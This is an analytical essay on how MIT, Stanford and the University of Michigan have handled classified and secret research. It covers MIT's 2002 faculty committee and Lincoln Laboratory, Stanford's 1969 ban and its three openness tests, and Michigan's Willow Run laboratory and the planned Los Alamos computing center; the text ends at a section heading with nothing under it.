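After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress and federal agencies put new limits on research. The USA Patriot Act barred certain people from possessing select agents, a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Officials were also asking universities to let them check unclassified results for "sensitive" information before publication. Early in 2002, MIT's provost, Robert Brown, and the chair of its faculty, Stephen Graves, appointed a committee to decide whether the 1975 rule was still adequate. According to MIT News' *New committee to look at Institute policies on scientific information access, disclosure*, the committee's questions included how students and professors should take part in classified projects at Lincoln Laboratory, and whether professors could use classified documents on campus, which the rule did not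 address.

Sheila Widnall, an aeronautics professor who had been Secretary of the Air Force under President Clinton, led the committee. Its other members included the Nobel physicist Jerome Friedman and Harvey Sapolsky, director of MIT's Security Studies Program. The members were unlikely to recommend an open campus out of hostility to the military.

The committee found that MIT had approved no exception since the rule took effect in 1975, which suggests that requiring the provost's approval worked as a prohibition in practice. But a count of approvals does not show how many professors asked, took their projects elsewhere or dropped them. The committee also heard that some faculty felt pressed into unwritten agreements with government and industry sponsors, on terms they could not have put in a contract. A sponsor might want early access to results, or hint at which graduate assistants were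 suitable. A professor who complied could lose a project's exemption from export controls without the university knowing, so the campus was less open than the absence of formal exceptions suggests.

The committee estimated that as many as 75 professors held security clearances, mostly through agencies such as the Energy Department and the Air Force, for advisory work or off-campus research. It considered this work valuable, arguing that classified programs tend to decline in quality when no qualified outsider examines them. It also conceded that more professors and students would take part if MIT allowed classified research on campus.

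### Why the committee kept the campus open

The committee argued against secret research on campus largely on practical grounds. Closed offices, laboratories and computer systems would shut out foreign students and visitors and create "two separate classes of individuals on campus". Department heads would need clearances to judge the quality of their own professors' work, and colleagues without clearances could not assess it for promotion. MIT would in effect have to run a second research administration alongside the ordinary one.

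The committee thought classified research would also harm people who had never agreed to secrecy. If a doctoral student worked in an area where professors were also doing classified research, officials would be more likely to classify the thesis, either partway through or on completion. A paper with only unclassified findings might need government review if one of its coauthors also did secret work. The government had occasionally classified the results of unclassified projects, and the committee reported that this had affected students' theses and publications.

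These are stronger reasons than a general preference for publishing. A professor who accepts a secret contract consents to its terms, but students working nearby do not, and universities have few ways to keep the two apart in one building. The argument is weaker for a small project that needs a secure room for a few months and has no students near it. To oppose even that kind of project, the committee relied on a broader claim that American security depends on scientific progress, which in turn depends on openness. It did not measure how much one secure room would harm science.

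The report therefore recommended that MIT do no classified research on campus, which would have removed even the provost's power to make exceptions. It also proposed that MIT store no classified documents there, so that the university could state this "unequivocally". The report lists one safe on campus that could hold material up to the Secret level, but states that the campus held no classified documents.

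The committee recommended that no student should need a clearance or access to classified material to do thesis research, and that thesis defenses should be open to everyone at MIT. It would let a sponsor check a thesis quickly, as a company does for patents. If a review took longer, or led to classification of any part of a thesis, the committee said MIT should treat that area of research as off limits for students.

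"Sensitive" documents were a harder case because nobody had defined the term. The committee reasoned that well-understood laws govern classified research, while a contract officer could declare almost anything sensitive. MIT had refused every contract clause restricting "sensitive" material, and the committee wanted it to continue refusing them and to keep any document marked "sensitive" or "no foreign nationals" off campus. The Federation of American Scientists (2002), which follows government secrecy, welcomed this part of the report as useful evidence from practice. Rules on controlled unclassified information have since given many such labels a formal meaning, which addresses their vagueness but not the objection to excluding foreign students.

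MIT had less choice about select agents, because the restrictions came from a statute and could not be negotiated out of a contract. The Patriot Act excluded certain foreign nationals, people convicted of some crimes and people with a history of some mental illnesses. The committee found this inconsistent with MIT's principles, though few MIT laboratories were affected at the time. It suggested time limits on new contracts in the field and said that MIT might one day rightly decide to leave it. A university that insists on complete openness may have to give up research in a field that Congress regulates directly.

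The committee allowed one exception to openness on campus. If the government urgently needed MIT's equipment or experts in an emergency, for example to analyze biological material for evidence after an attack, the committee said MIT should help, with restricted access if necessary, provided the provost agreed and the arrangement had a fixed end. The committee distinguished such help from research, so the exception would not have covered a standing program to test dangerous materials.

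### What MIT adopted

Brown praised the report in June 2002, saying it would "help guide our policies" (MIT News, *MIT panel urges off-campus sites for classified research*), but he did not commit to particular recommendations. MIT was already doing some of what the committee proposed, such as refusing classified theses and refusing reviews for "sensitive" information, so its later agreement with the report is weak evidence that the report changed anything.

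MIT did not add the proposed flat ban to its rule. The version it quotes in 2025 still allows exceptions for classification, on the same two conditions as before 2002. The committee also wanted a standing faculty committee to monitor exceptions, whereas the 2025 plan has an administrator approve export-control exceptions.

Its advice on theses is closer to current practice. MIT Libraries' *MIT Specifications for Thesis Preparation* advises students to include only findings they may share publicly and to leave time for any required review by an outside sponsor or agency. MIT may still delay a thesis for security reasons, as *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication* explains, but it tries to keep any delay as short as possible.

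The rule's wording apparently has not changed during the recent argument over research security. MIT's *Update History*, which records revisions to the manual from 2010 into 2026, lists no change to the policy on open research. MIT updated a neighboring section, *Research Policy and Research Support*, in May 2024. Under that section, MIT still refuses contract clauses that would jeopardize its research environment, except in the "rare instances" that Section 14.2 permits. The section also commits MIT to public service, especially to government, when this does not impair its primary functions. MIT relies on Lincoln to meet both commitments.

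### Lincoln as the outlet

Lincoln Laboratory is a federally funded research and development center that MIT runs under a government contract. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Initial New Hire Onboarding Security Guidance* (2019), the laboratory holds a Top Secret facility clearance and its sponsors regularly check its security. In 2002 the committee proposed that professors with classified work do it at Lincoln Laboratory or at Draper Laboratory, the former Instrumentation Laboratory. It also proposed that MIT hold clearances for those who needed them, because a new clearance could take up to 18 months and a professor without one could not respond quickly to a government request.

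Draper already served this purpose on a small scale. Several professors went there to read classified documents, although most of its space was unclassified. It also supported fifty to sixty MIT graduate students, whom professors and Draper staff supervised together. MIT had given up the laboratory in 1973, but in 2002 an MIT committee recommended closer ties with it so that the campus could stay open.

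The argument for this arrangement is that it lets the university serve the government without imposing secrecy on people who did not choose it. Widnall told Congress in 2002 that the committee was willing to see MIT do classified research "on all topics within MIT's expertise", but unanimously wanted the campus to be free and open. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Balance Research With Security Demands* reported that Charles Vest, MIT's president, defended the same balance at a conference, saying, "Research thrives on openness and suffers in isolation." A professor can work some days at Lincoln and others in a campus laboratory where a student from any country may join any project.

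The opposing argument is that MIT has only moved the conflict a few miles, to a place where the university's principles do not apply. The 2002 report partly supports this. Lincoln's contract required government approval to release any information from the laboratory, even if it was unclassified. If a professor on campus worked with Lincoln staff, the Defense Department might claim the right to review the professor's papers, even when Lincoln had not paid for the research. The committee considered such reviews inconsistent with its recommendations and suggested that MIT seek a separate fund for joint fundamental research that would not be subject to them.

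MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* still warns researchers that projects there are limited to US citizens and other authorized US persons, which can exclude students and postdoctoral researchers and lead to limits on publication. A senior professor who is a citizen can work both on campus and at the laboratory, while a foreign colleague cannot. Months of secret work may add little to a younger professor's case for tenure, because most reviewers cannot read it.

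Even so, moving classified work to Lincoln Laboratory can reduce the conflict it causes. On campus, secrecy would affect the students of anyone who accepted it and the people working nearby, while at Lincoln it mostly affects people who have chosen to work there. The critics are right that some restrictions follow a professor back to campus, but they are fewer than a secure laboratory inside a department would bring. The arrangement requires a laboratory like Lincoln, with cleared buildings and a sponsor willing to support the project, which most universities do not have.

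### An allegation MIT could not investigate

The committee also wanted MIT to make sure that Lincoln's research met the university's standards of "independence and quality". A dispute already under way showed how difficult that was. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and prominent critic of missile defense, alleged that Lincoln staff who took part in a government review of a 1997 missile defense test had helped conceal failings in the test. The flight was meant to find out whether a sensor could tell a warhead from decoys.

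A university normally investigates an accusation like this itself. It collects the data, questions the researchers and reports to the agency that paid for the work. MIT's preliminary inquiry recommended a full investigation, but much of the evidence was classified and the Defense Department would not give the investigators access to it. In late 2004 Brown announced that MIT could not proceed. The university was still dealing with the allegation in 2006, when it issued a report.

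A study of how a sensor confuses warheads with decoys would be useful to an enemy, so the department had an ordinary reason to guard it, and its refusal does not show that the accusation was true. But the department also sponsored the program in question and decided what the investigators could see. The clearances that the 2002 committee wanted for professors would not have solved this, since the agency must also accept that a cleared person has a need to know. MIT employed the people under suspicion and was responsible for the integrity of their work, yet it could not examine that work without the department's consent.

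As defenders of the campus rule can point out, the same thing would have happened if the review had taken place in Cambridge with students nearby. The case therefore counts against a university's ability to vouch for any classified research, wherever it is done. It is also awkward for MIT's critics, because MIT's management of Lincoln gave Postol grounds to keep asking for the evidence, though it did not get the evidence released. If MIT had given up Lincoln along with the Instrumentation Laboratory, it would have had no duty to investigate, and Postol could not have called on his own university to pursue the complaint.

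## Stanford and the 1969 resolution against secret research

On April 24, 1969, Stanford's faculty Senate voted to end secret research on campus, within a week of the end of a student occupation of an electronics laboratory. Stanford's rule has no exception for the national good, whereas MIT's campus rule, which came six years later, let the provost approve such exceptions. Both sides in the dispute that led to Stanford's rule claimed to be defending academic freedom. People who want classified research back at Stanford still use the argument its engineers made in 1966.

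### The engineers' defense

It was common knowledge among Stanford's engineers that they had long worked under secret military contracts, but most of the university learned of it in May 1966, after news that the CIA had secretly paid for work at other universities led students and professors to ask about their own. The administration admitted that the Stanford Electronics Laboratories had been running a CIA-sponsored study of electronic communications and surveillance for eight years and also held classified contracts from the armed services. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) describes fifty students and faculty members picketing the administrative offices and President Wallace Sterling demanding a full account of the secret work on his own campus.

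Frederick Terman, who had built up Stanford's defense research as dean of engineering and then provost, argued that academic freedom also protected professors who chose to do classified research. He added that Harvard publicly banned such work but let its professors do it as consultants or through joint programs with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he wrote to Sterling.

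William Rambo, who ran the electronics laboratories, told the faculty that there was little secrecy to object to. Most of the building that housed the classified work was open to anyone, and its elderly guard carried no gun. Virtually all the professors and a third of the students held clearances. Rambo meant these figures to be reassuring, but they also imply that two thirds of the students had no clearance, so part of what nearly every professor was working on may have been closed to them.

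A faculty subcommittee spent the next year surveying the classified projects. It found little evidence that security restrictions had eroded academic values and largely endorsed existing practice, including student participation. It said that keeping students out of work their professors were free to do would be "a most objectionable form of paternalism". Because its members had looked at actual projects, their finding is better evidence than most of what either side said in 1969, though their survey could easily have missed students who had stayed away from those projects. That September the Academic Council, the assembly of Stanford's professors, adopted its own rules, which the Senate amended and reaffirmed in 1969.

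### The occupation and the vote

In April 1967 a student-run college called The Experiment published a detailed account of "war research" at Stanford. Its main target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit contract research organization that the university had set up in 1946 to help regional industry. SRI lost money until a new director sought military contracts. By 1965 the government provided 82 percent of its revenue, and more than three quarters of that came from the military. SRI studied land reform in Vietnam, surveillance of insurgents in Thailand, and chemical weapons. In 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, and the university held $16.4 million.

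On April 3, 1969, the antiwar groups met and agreed to demand that the university and SRI end all classified research, as well as any research on chemical warfare and counterinsurgency, classified or not. Six days later students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of the classified work took place. The university said in a press release, included in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive* of documents from the movement, that the students aimed to prevent classified research there. They set up a child care center and a bookstore in the laboratory and used its print shop to publish exposés of its work. They left after nine days, when President Kenneth Pitzer threatened to suspend them. On April 18 some 8,000 people gathered outdoors and voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the research.

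Before the Senate voted, the dean of engineering, Joseph Pettit, announced that his school would accept no more classified contracts and would end its existing ones as quickly as possible. He wanted to prevent restrictions that he feared would be "hasty" or "unworkable". The Senate passed its resolution anyway, in a mood that Rambo called "near hysteria". Since Pettit had already promised to end the contracts, the resolution itself may not have ended many. But it made the decision harder to reverse, because a later dean could have dropped Pettit's policy without a vote.

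The Senate adopted a rule against secrecy but did not address the protesters' objections to particular kinds of research. The April 3 Movement, which had already written its own guidelines and set up a review board, responded with more proposals for controlling research. That fall, graduate students organized a course on defense research at Stanford and compiled a file of about a hundred Pentagon contracts. Professors tended to describe their projects as broad scientific questions, while the Pentagon officials who monitored the same contracts described military applications. When the students asked about this, the Army's chief scientist replied that what counts as basic research depends on who is looking at it. The resolution let professors keep this money as long as the work was open.

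### Where the contracts and SRI went

The electronics laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that no longer qualified under the new rule. Many researchers talked of leaving and taking their contracts with them, and some did. The Systems Techniques Laboratory, which protesters had marched on earlier, had closed by the fall. Twenty-five of its staff went to SRI with $800,000 in contracts and $300,000 in overhead, and six others went into business for themselves.

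If the $800,000 was part of the $2 million, about 40 percent of the affected work continued at an organization a couple of miles away. Leslie does not trace the rest, some of which may have ended or continued in a form that could be published. Even so, the Stanford case is better evidence that a secrecy rule displaces work than anything in MIT's history, where the campus rule of 1975 came after most secret projects had left.

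SRI was itself leaving the university. In October 1968 Stanford's acting president, Robert Glaser, appointed a twelve-member committee to consider SRI's future. The majority recommended selling SRI to itself, with covenants barring chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Some members thought nobody could enforce covenants that vague and wanted Stanford to get the best price and spend the money well. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and turn it to other purposes, because selling it would leave the research unchanged. Bauer and Cleaver, who wrote a dissenting report, saw the committee as a way of putting off an inevitable confrontation.

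SRI's employees had little sympathy for any restrictions. On May 13 the trustees decided to give up SRI without conditions, though they hoped it would take on more social research. They argued that special restraints would cripple a first-rate laboratory, and that a merger would commit Stanford to applied contract work on a scale unusual for a university. Students blocked the entrance to an SRI annex, and police used clubs and tear gas to drive them back to campus. In January 1970 the trustees presented a plan for SRI to buy itself by paying 1 percent of its gross operating revenue each year, up to $25 million in all. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, the payments would have taken more than forty years.

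The radicals were right that selling SRI would not affect its research. SRI kept its military contracts and gained some of the university's, much as MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory continued its missile work after separating from MIT in 1973. Stanford also gave up whatever influence it might have used over SRI.

### Three tests of secrecy

The resolution is still the basis of Stanford's rule. The rule was titled "Secrecy in Research" until 2000, according to Stanford University's *Recent Policy Updates*, and the current version dates from April 2016. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* begins with the principle that all interested persons should have access to the data, processes and final results of research. It then bars any research program that requires secrecy, as determined by meeting any one of three tests.

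Under the first test, a program requires secrecy if any part of the sponsoring or granting documents is "not freely publishable". A project could produce entirely open results and still fail the test because its contract had a classified annex.

Under the second test, which concerns results, a program fails if there is a reasonable basis to expect that an outside sponsor will restrict publication of any document from the project for more than 90 days. The sponsor may use the 90 days to check whether a paper reveals information that the sponsor is entitled to keep confidential. Because the test is based on expectation, Stanford doesn't have to wait for a sponsor to block a paper. Ordinary classified contracts fail, and so do unclassified contracts that let an agency indefinitely withhold approval to publish.

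The third test concerns secrecy within the research group. A program fails if it needs confidential data "so centrally related to the research" that a member without access to them could not take part fully in all its intellectually significant portions. Suppose four people are designing a sensor and only three may see the measurements that show whether it works. The fourth could build parts of it but could not judge the design, so the project would fail the test even if the group could eventually publish everything.

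All three tests concern limits that come from outside the research group or divide its members. None of them covers researchers who accept no such limits and decide for themselves to leave a dangerous detail out of a paper, although the general principle of access to data and processes weighs against doing so.

Under separate rules, nobody should begin a thesis if, when the topic is set, there is a substantial possibility that it will become secret, and Stanford should not award a degree for a secret thesis. In appointments and promotions, the university should consider only scholarly activities that every member of the Advisory Board, the faculty body that reviews such cases, can examine. This rule also covers work done off campus, so a young professor who does excellent secret work at a national laboratory gets no credit for it unless the whole board can examine it.

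Stanford also may not sign a contract that stops it from disclosing the contract's existence, the sponsor's identity, the general nature of the inquiry, or the results. It makes exceptions for anonymous gifts that don't specify a line of research and for private sponsors who want anonymity to protect someone's privacy.

### What the rule allows

The most relevant exception for security work covers data under "export or other national security controls" that come from elsewhere and are only peripheral to the project. It requires that group members who are not allowed to see the data can still take part fully in all the intellectually significant portions of the work, and that there is no substantial basis to expect lasting restrictions on the final results or on more than a trivial part of the research process. In the sensor example, controlled information about how to run a borrowed test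 machine could qualify, but the test measurements could not.

The exception is narrow because it largely restates the second and third tests in terms of what is allowed. It does mean that a nondisclosure agreement is not forbidden in itself. Stanford University's *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy* permits a promise to keep export-controlled information confidential if the promise puts no other researcher on the project at a disadvantage and does not depend on giving up the right to publish. An outside source of confidential information may also check a draft paper before publication, but it must identify the specific sentences it thinks disclose its information.

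Longer publication delays are possible in two cases. In clinical research at several sites, where a committee decides on joint papers, the delay may last up to 24 months after all the sites finish. In other projects, the dean of research may approve a longer delay when it is in the best interests of the research. The request must explain the reason, name who will control publication, and guarantee that the investigator can publish within a defined period "regardless of other considerations". Students and trainees may not work on a project whose extended delay could hold up a thesis or the publication of their work.

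The dean can approve only a delay of defined length, which is the closest thing in the rule to a discretionary exception. The policy sets no maximum length, so a sponsor might in theory obtain several years. But the dean could not approve classified research, because its results stay secret until an agency decides otherwise. MIT's provost and Harvard's administration both have some room to approve such research.

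Stanford's openness policy allows military sponsorship. In 2007 sixty faculty members signed a letter raising concerns about Stanford's part in a five-year, $105 million computing research program with the Army. According to Stanford Magazine's *No Conflict Found in Army Agreement*, the Senate's Committee on Research concluded in May 2008 that the program was compatible with the policy because no classified research would take place on campus or involve Stanford faculty. The committee did not address the ethics of military research.

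### The case for bringing classified research back

The fullest recent argument against the ban is *Reinstate Classified Research at Stanford*, published in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that has campaigned on research security. The article is undated but must be from 2018 or later, because it uses the name that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit took that year. The Review asks the Senate to let professors accept classified funding again, "with appropriate ethical controls".

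Its main reason is geopolitical. It argues that the Vietnam War is long over, and that Iran, Russia and China will use their universities to develop technology while exploiting the openness of American ones. It adds that Silicon Valley companies have backed away from defense work under pressure from their employees, and that startups want to grow faster than the Pentagon's classified programs allow. Stanford could fill the gap by combining long-term grants with its record of turning research into companies, to produce "more Palantirs and Andurils". These examples weaken the argument somewhat, because both companies were founded while Stanford's ban was in force.

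The Review also accuses Stanford of a double standard for insisting on openness about domestic research money while tolerating obscure foreign funding. On paper the rule treats foreign and American sponsors alike, and a contract that hid a foreign government's identity would break it. But the exception for anonymous gifts gives the complaint some merit. Stanford also agreed in October 2023 to pay $1.9 million to settle federal allegations that it had knowingly failed to disclose professors' foreign support in grant proposals. That case concerned Stanford's disclosures to federal agencies, not secret research, and lifting the ban would not have fixed it.

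The article concedes that classified projects would make Stanford a bigger target for espionage, but says separate, closed units for fields such as quantum computing and AI chips would protect the most sensitive work. Stanford officials accept part of this argument. George Triantis, a senior research administrator, told the Senate in January 2024 that the government worries about a "window of vulnerability" between a discovery and its publication, when a foreign rival could gain months of advantage. A closed unit would narrow that window, but it would exclude the foreign students and colleagues whom the present rule is partly meant to protect.

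The article's last argument, which is Terman's, is that a professor who wants to do classified work out of patriotism also has academic freedom, and that permission would oblige nobody else to join in. One answer from defenders of the ban is that professors already have most of this freedom, because Stanford lets them do classified work on their own time at national laboratories, companies or government agencies. PSU Vanguard's *Government's need for secrecy collides with academia's need for openness*, a report from after the September 11 attacks, describes Stanford as firm in its ban even as MIT was reconsidering its own restrictions. Sidney Drell, a former deputy director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, told the paper that secrecy "has got a real place". He had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades but thought classified research on campus would inevitably interfere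 with education.

This answer leaves Stanford open to the charge Terman made against Harvard, since it benefits from its professors' secret expertise without taking on secret research itself. It also limits professors, who cannot bring uncleared students or the campus laboratory with them when they work elsewhere.

MIT's faculty committee gave a better answer in 2002, when it said that secret work on campus affects people who never agreed to it. Academic freedom protects professors from punishment for what they study, but it does not normally oblige a university to sign every contract they want. The engineers' argument would be much stronger against a rule that forbade professors to do secret work anywhere, but Stanford has never had such a rule.

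If academic freedom requires the university to allow secret contracts, it would seem to require letting companies veto papers too, and few defenders of classified research want that.

### Recent pressure on the rule

Pressure on the policy now comes at least as much from conditions on unclassified grants. At the same Senate meeting in January 2024, the dean of research, David Studdert, asked whether Stanford should "revisit its openness and nondiscrimination policies" to balance access to funding against its values. The Stanford Daily's *Faculty debate undue foreign influence in research* (2024) quotes him describing "a collision, or a tension" between the policies and the new grant forms. Triantis expected that professors might face long federal reviews before publication and have to screen staff for ties to certain countries. A companion policy, Stanford University's *Nondiscrimination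 in Research Agreements*, bars agreements that discriminate by citizenship, though it also allows exceptions. Studdert preferred to settle conflicts case by case, but Stanford University's *Faculty needed in addressing university speech, committee says* (2024) reports his warning that this might not be sustainable if the requirements kept growing.

The Senate does not appear to have changed the rule since then. The Committee on Research must review it every year and did so on January 7, 2026, together with the nondiscrimination policy. Stanford University's *Academic Council Committee on Research* lists slides from that meeting under the title "Policy Update", but no amendment followed. The Senate's votes on research policy that year were on other subjects. In January it rejected new rules on authorship, and in April it amended the policy on free public access to papers, which has a similar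 name but is unrelated to secrecy. In The Stanford Daily's *Levin highlights University contribution to technology, research at annual Academic Council meeting* (2026), the Senate chair's summary of the year's decisions includes none on classified research. The Senate's October and November meetings dealt with student discipline, grading and attendance, according to Schmidt's *Faculty Senate reviews University grading, attendance policy* (2026) and her earlier report.

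The only substantive change concerns SLAC, the accelerator laboratory that Stanford runs for the Energy Department on university land. *SLAC Policy on Conduct of Research* (Kao, 2020), a memorandum from the laboratory's then director to its researchers, had confirmed that their research was subject to Stanford's research policies. In February 2023 the Committee on Research discussed a restricted project at SLAC under the openness rule. Stanford University (2025) then published a new handbook chapter, dated October 27, under the authority of Studdert and SLAC's director, John Sarrao. The openness rule still applies to SLAC's research, but no longer to maintenance and operations or to "service activities conducted in support of SLAC's governmental mission". MIT, by contrast, exempts Lincoln Laboratory altogether.

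The chapter does not define those service activities. If the Energy Department asked SLAC to test a device or software and keep the findings closed, Stanford would have to decide whether the job was research or a service. The dean of research and SLAC's director, or people they appoint, can settle such questions and grant exceptions. The Committee on Research discussed the chapter in February 2026, more than three months after it took effect.

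## Michigan: Willow Run, and the Los Alamos computing center approved in 2026

In the early 1970s the University of Michigan, like MIT and Stanford, gave up a large laboratory that did mostly secret military research. In November 2026 its governing board approved a $1.25 billion computing center whose main user will be Los Alamos National Laboratory, the government laboratory in New Mexico that designs nuclear weapons. Most of the center's work will probably be classified. Los Alamos staff will do that work in their own part of the building, so it is unclear whether university rules on research contracts apply.

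### Willow Run Laboratories

During the Second World War, Michigan professors worked in their campus laboratories under more than thirty classified contracts, on subjects such as radar jamming and explosives. After the war the university wanted to continue military research but keep it apart from ordinary teaching, so in 1946 it set up a facility at Willow Run airport, about fifteen miles from downtown Ann Arbor, where Ford had built B-24 bombers. The government sold the university the plant for one dollar on the understanding that it would do military research there.

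Joy Rohde (2026), a historian who teaches public policy at Michigan, describes Willow Run in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, a brief critical of the new center. She reports that the laboratory had 300 to 400 employees in its early years, and that the university did not let them join its faculty. They worked on the BOMARC antiaircraft missile and on ways to find people and vehicles on a battlefield by radar, heat or sound. Most of the contracts were classified, and they brought in far more money than the federal research that professors did on campus. The BOMARC contract was worth $9 million in 1956. Project Michigan, a combat surveillance research program, was worth $9 million in 1959 alone and $28 million by 1963.

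The separation kept secrecy off the campus but caused problems at the laboratory. In 1949 the laboratory's director complained that it contributed nothing to the university's educational mission. Professors had no interest in applied weapons work, and the laboratory's researchers had low morale and often left.

In the 1950s the university asked a committee of science and engineering professors to assess the laboratory. They considered whether a university should take on projects that its faculty would not ordinarily choose, and whether it should recruit scientists who would never teach. They could not "agree on any basic justification" for Michigan's involvement. They briefly considered separating the laboratory from the university but decided that the defense money was too valuable to give up. Their failure to find a justification is more significant because scientists and engineers were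 likely to be sympathetic to the laboratory.

The committee recommended closer ties between the laboratory and the campus. The university gave a few Willow Run researchers joint appointments and set aside $250,000 from Project Michigan, about 5 percent of the contract, for professors' basic research with "possible applications to combat surveillance". Grants went to physicists, engineers, psychologists, psychiatrists and philosophers. The laboratory's overseers justified the less obvious grants by saying the proposals related to how human operators cope with too much surveillance data.

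### The 1968 rules and the break with Willow Run

The laboratory's defenders said that the university had an "inferred obligation" to help solve national security problems and that a university was a better place for the work than a for-profit company. They also warned that Michigan, which ranked fifth among universities in defense contracts, would fall behind if it withdrew.

University leaders sometimes played down the military purpose. Harlan Hatcher, the president, told the public that a $10 million observatory in Hawaii, which the laboratory was to design and build for the Pentagon, would study "space vehicles in flight". Willow Run researchers told the student newspaper, the *Michigan Daily*, that this description was a standing joke among them because everyone knew the observatory was for tracking ballistic missiles.

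The Vietnam War made the laboratory harder to justify. Its experts in sound and ground vibration developed devices that American forces used to detect guerrillas, and some of its staff traveled to Vietnam and Thailand to help the military. In 1965, professors began a five-year investigation of the university's classified research. In 1968, the Faculty Senate and the Regents, the university's elected governing board, approved new rules for sponsored research.

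The 1968 rules barred the university from accepting contracts for research "the specific purpose of which is to destroy human life or incapacitate human beings". The words "specific purpose" left room for argument about whether this covered a sensor that locates guerrillas for others to shoot. The rules also barred contracts that required outside approval before publication, unless the research would "make a significant contribution to the advancement of knowledge". This exception was broad, since most researchers believe their work advances knowledge.

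Rohde says Willow Run's contracts did not meet the new standard, but the university kept the laboratory for four more years, until the Regents severed ties in 1972. The rules may have mattered mainly because they gave the laboratory's opponents a standard to hold the Regents to.

The laboratory became an independent nonprofit, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, and continued researching radar and infrared sensing for military and civilian sponsors. As with MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute, divestment changed the laboratory's management more than its research.

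Rohde argues that losing Willow Run neither harmed Michigan's intellectual life nor made the country more vulnerable. The first claim is plausible. By 1987 Michigan had a research budget of $182 million, and only 4.4 percent of its research grants came from the Defense Department, so it had found other money. Nobody can say how much larger the budget would have been with the laboratory, but the decline its defenders predicted did not happen. The second claim proves little, because the military could go on using the same researchers under another name.

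Secrecy also hindered environmental research while the laboratory still belonged to the university. Willow Run's sensors could have detected corn blight, oil spills and deforestation, but the military sponsors stopped its researchers when they tried to share the technology with Michigan's environmental scientists.

### Looser rules, and little classified research

In April 1987 the Regents dropped the ban on research meant to kill or incapacitate people. According to Lincoln (1987) in the *Michigan Daily*, the dispute had begun two years earlier, when the university rejected a proposed classified project. Both factions of the committee that reviewed the rules wanted to abolish the ban. Nine of the committee's twelve members still wanted to require researchers to publish within a year after their funding ended, but the Regents did not adopt that condition. They also abolished the panel that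 had reviewed classified proposals and left decisions on those proposals to department chairs, deans and the vice president for research.

Daniel Axelrod, a physics professor, predicted that the new policy would be "an open-door policy to accepting as many defense contracts as possible". Neil Gerl of the university's research administration expected no change in the amount of such work. At the time, Michigan had two classified projects, together worth less than $500,000.

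Gerl was right about the amount. The yearly counts in the University of Michigan's *Implementation of the Regents' Policy on Research Grants, Contracts, and Agreements, FY06* (2007) add up to 25 requests to accept classified restrictions over 19 years, with only two in the last eleven years. Axelrod had some reason to worry about the review, since the vice president refused only one of the 25. Officials were about as lenient toward other unusual limits on openness, refusing 7 of 192 requests. Some professors may have dropped doubtful projects before making a formal request.

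Michigan relaxed its rule and kept the facility clearance that let its researchers use classified information, but it received hardly any proposals. Something else must have discouraged most of its researchers, perhaps the difficulty of involving students or getting clearances, or a lack of sponsors who wanted secret work done at a university. An absolute ban like Stanford's could still drive secret research elsewhere, but Michigan's experience suggests that lifting a ban may change little by itself.

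Michigan let its clearance lapse in 2011, when the last projects that needed it ended. Hu (2019), then vice president for research, explained in *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access To, Management, Handling, and Protection* that the Office of Naval Research had sponsored its reinstatement for two engineering projects. The researchers would need classified information but could publish their results.

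The Regents have since revised the arrangement several times. *Report of Emergency Action Taken* (Kinsey, 2026), by the university's secretary, records that they amended it by an emergency vote on April 24, 2026, because of an imminent deadline. They changed it again the next month at the direction of the Defense Department's security agency. Under the version in *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access to, Management, Handling, and Protection* (Lupia, 2026), the president is the senior official responsible. He and six others, including the chair and vice chair of the Regents, must hold or obtain Top Secret clearances, whereas the 2019 committee needed only Secret ones. The higher level could be preparation for the Los Alamos center, but neither resolution mentions the center, and the university's other defense research might explain the change.

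### What Michigan and Los Alamos plan to build

Michigan and Los Alamos announced the computing center in December 2024. They had worked together for decades and jointly published nearly 2,000 papers. The center will stand along Textile Road in Ypsilanti Township, a few miles from the old Willow Run plant. The university considered Willow Run at the township's request but rejected it because of contamination and complicated property rights.

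In 1946 the University of Michigan deliberately put its secret laboratory off campus. For the Los Alamos computing center, the university says on its project page that it first looked for a site on its Ann Arbor campus but found none with enough electrical capacity, water and space. The choice of site still puts the classified work some miles from the students.

The university gives the following division of the $1.25 billion cost:

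| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, direct contribution | $300 million |
| University, direct contribution | $220 million |
| Financing that the university will "facilitate" | $630 million |
| State of Michigan, grant | $100 million |

Los Alamos's share is less certain than the table suggests. Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, reports that Domenico Grasso, the university's president, told Representative Debbie Dingell in a letter that Los Alamos had made no commitment of funds and that each activity would need its own agreement. The letter and the table are compatible if the $300 million is what the partners intend to put into a later contract. But Grasso and Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, also told Dingell in July that the laboratory had neither finalized nor budgeted its computing plans beyond its next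 machine (Grasso, 2026). If Congress or the Energy Department changed its mind, the university could be left with much of the debt and a building designed for Los Alamos.

Rohde adds the university's direct contribution to the financing it will arrange, for a total of $850 million, and says that Michigan's support for Los Alamos will "dwarf its investment in all other research". The university spent $699 million of its own money on research in the 2025 fiscal year. But the $850 million is the cost of a building over many years, and most of it is borrowing that Los Alamos may eventually help repay. The university's direct contribution is less than a third of what it spends on research in a year.

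Accounts of Los Alamos's share of the center differ, partly because they measure different things. The university plans 240,000 square feet for the federal part and about 50,000 for its own, which gives Los Alamos about 83 percent of the space. Rohde rounds this to 85. WKAR's *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township* puts Los Alamos's share of the computing capacity at 90 percent, and capacity is the better measure of who will do the research. Jay Coghlan, director of the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, said in WEMU's *Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center will feed nuclear arms race* (2026) that Los Alamos would get 100 megawatts and the university 10. His total is higher than the university's figures, which have the whole center starting at about 50 megawatts and reaching at most 100, but his ratio gives Los Alamos about 91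 percent, close to WKAR's figure.

### Secrecy inside the center

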